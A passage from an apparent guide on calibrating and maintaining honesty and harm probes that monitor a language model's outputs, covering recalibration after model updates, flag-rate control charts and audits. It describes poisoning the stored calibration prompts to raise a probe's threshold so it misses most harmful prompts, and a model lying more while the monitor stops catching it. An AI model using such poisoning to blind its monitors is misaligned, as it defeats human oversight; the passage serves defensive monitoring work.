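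However, the stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Lies mistakenly labelled as honest could raise an honesty monitor's threshold in the same way.

When the model is updated, it should answer the stored questions again, because the honesty monitor scores what the model writes. Reviewers should then check which of the new answers are honest. The operator also has to measure the repair and corruption rates again, since a steering vector built from the old model's activations may affect the new model differently.

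The operator also needs to recalibrate when the tasks, users or system prompt change. A change of hardware may matter less. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on a different type of graphics processor, the FPR changed by less than 1%.

Between planned checks, the operator can watch the flag rate. If the monitor normally flags 210 of 10,000 outputs a week, chance alone would rarely move the count outside the range of about 165 to 255. This range assumes independent alarms, so an operator whose alarms come in clusters should set wider limits based on past weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes similar control charts for medical AI and suggests tracking earlier outcomes when the final ones take a long time.

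If the flag rate rises suddenly, the model may be lying more or the monitor may be raising more false alarms. The operator can find out which by checking a random sample of the new flags. If the rate falls, the model may be lying less or the monitor may have stopped detecting its lies, and only an audit of unflagged outputs can show which. A change in how often the model lies can also be offset by a change in the monitor's errors, so audits should continue even when the flag rate is steady. While investigating a change, the operator can return the monitor to silent running, which required changing one setting in Wu's system.
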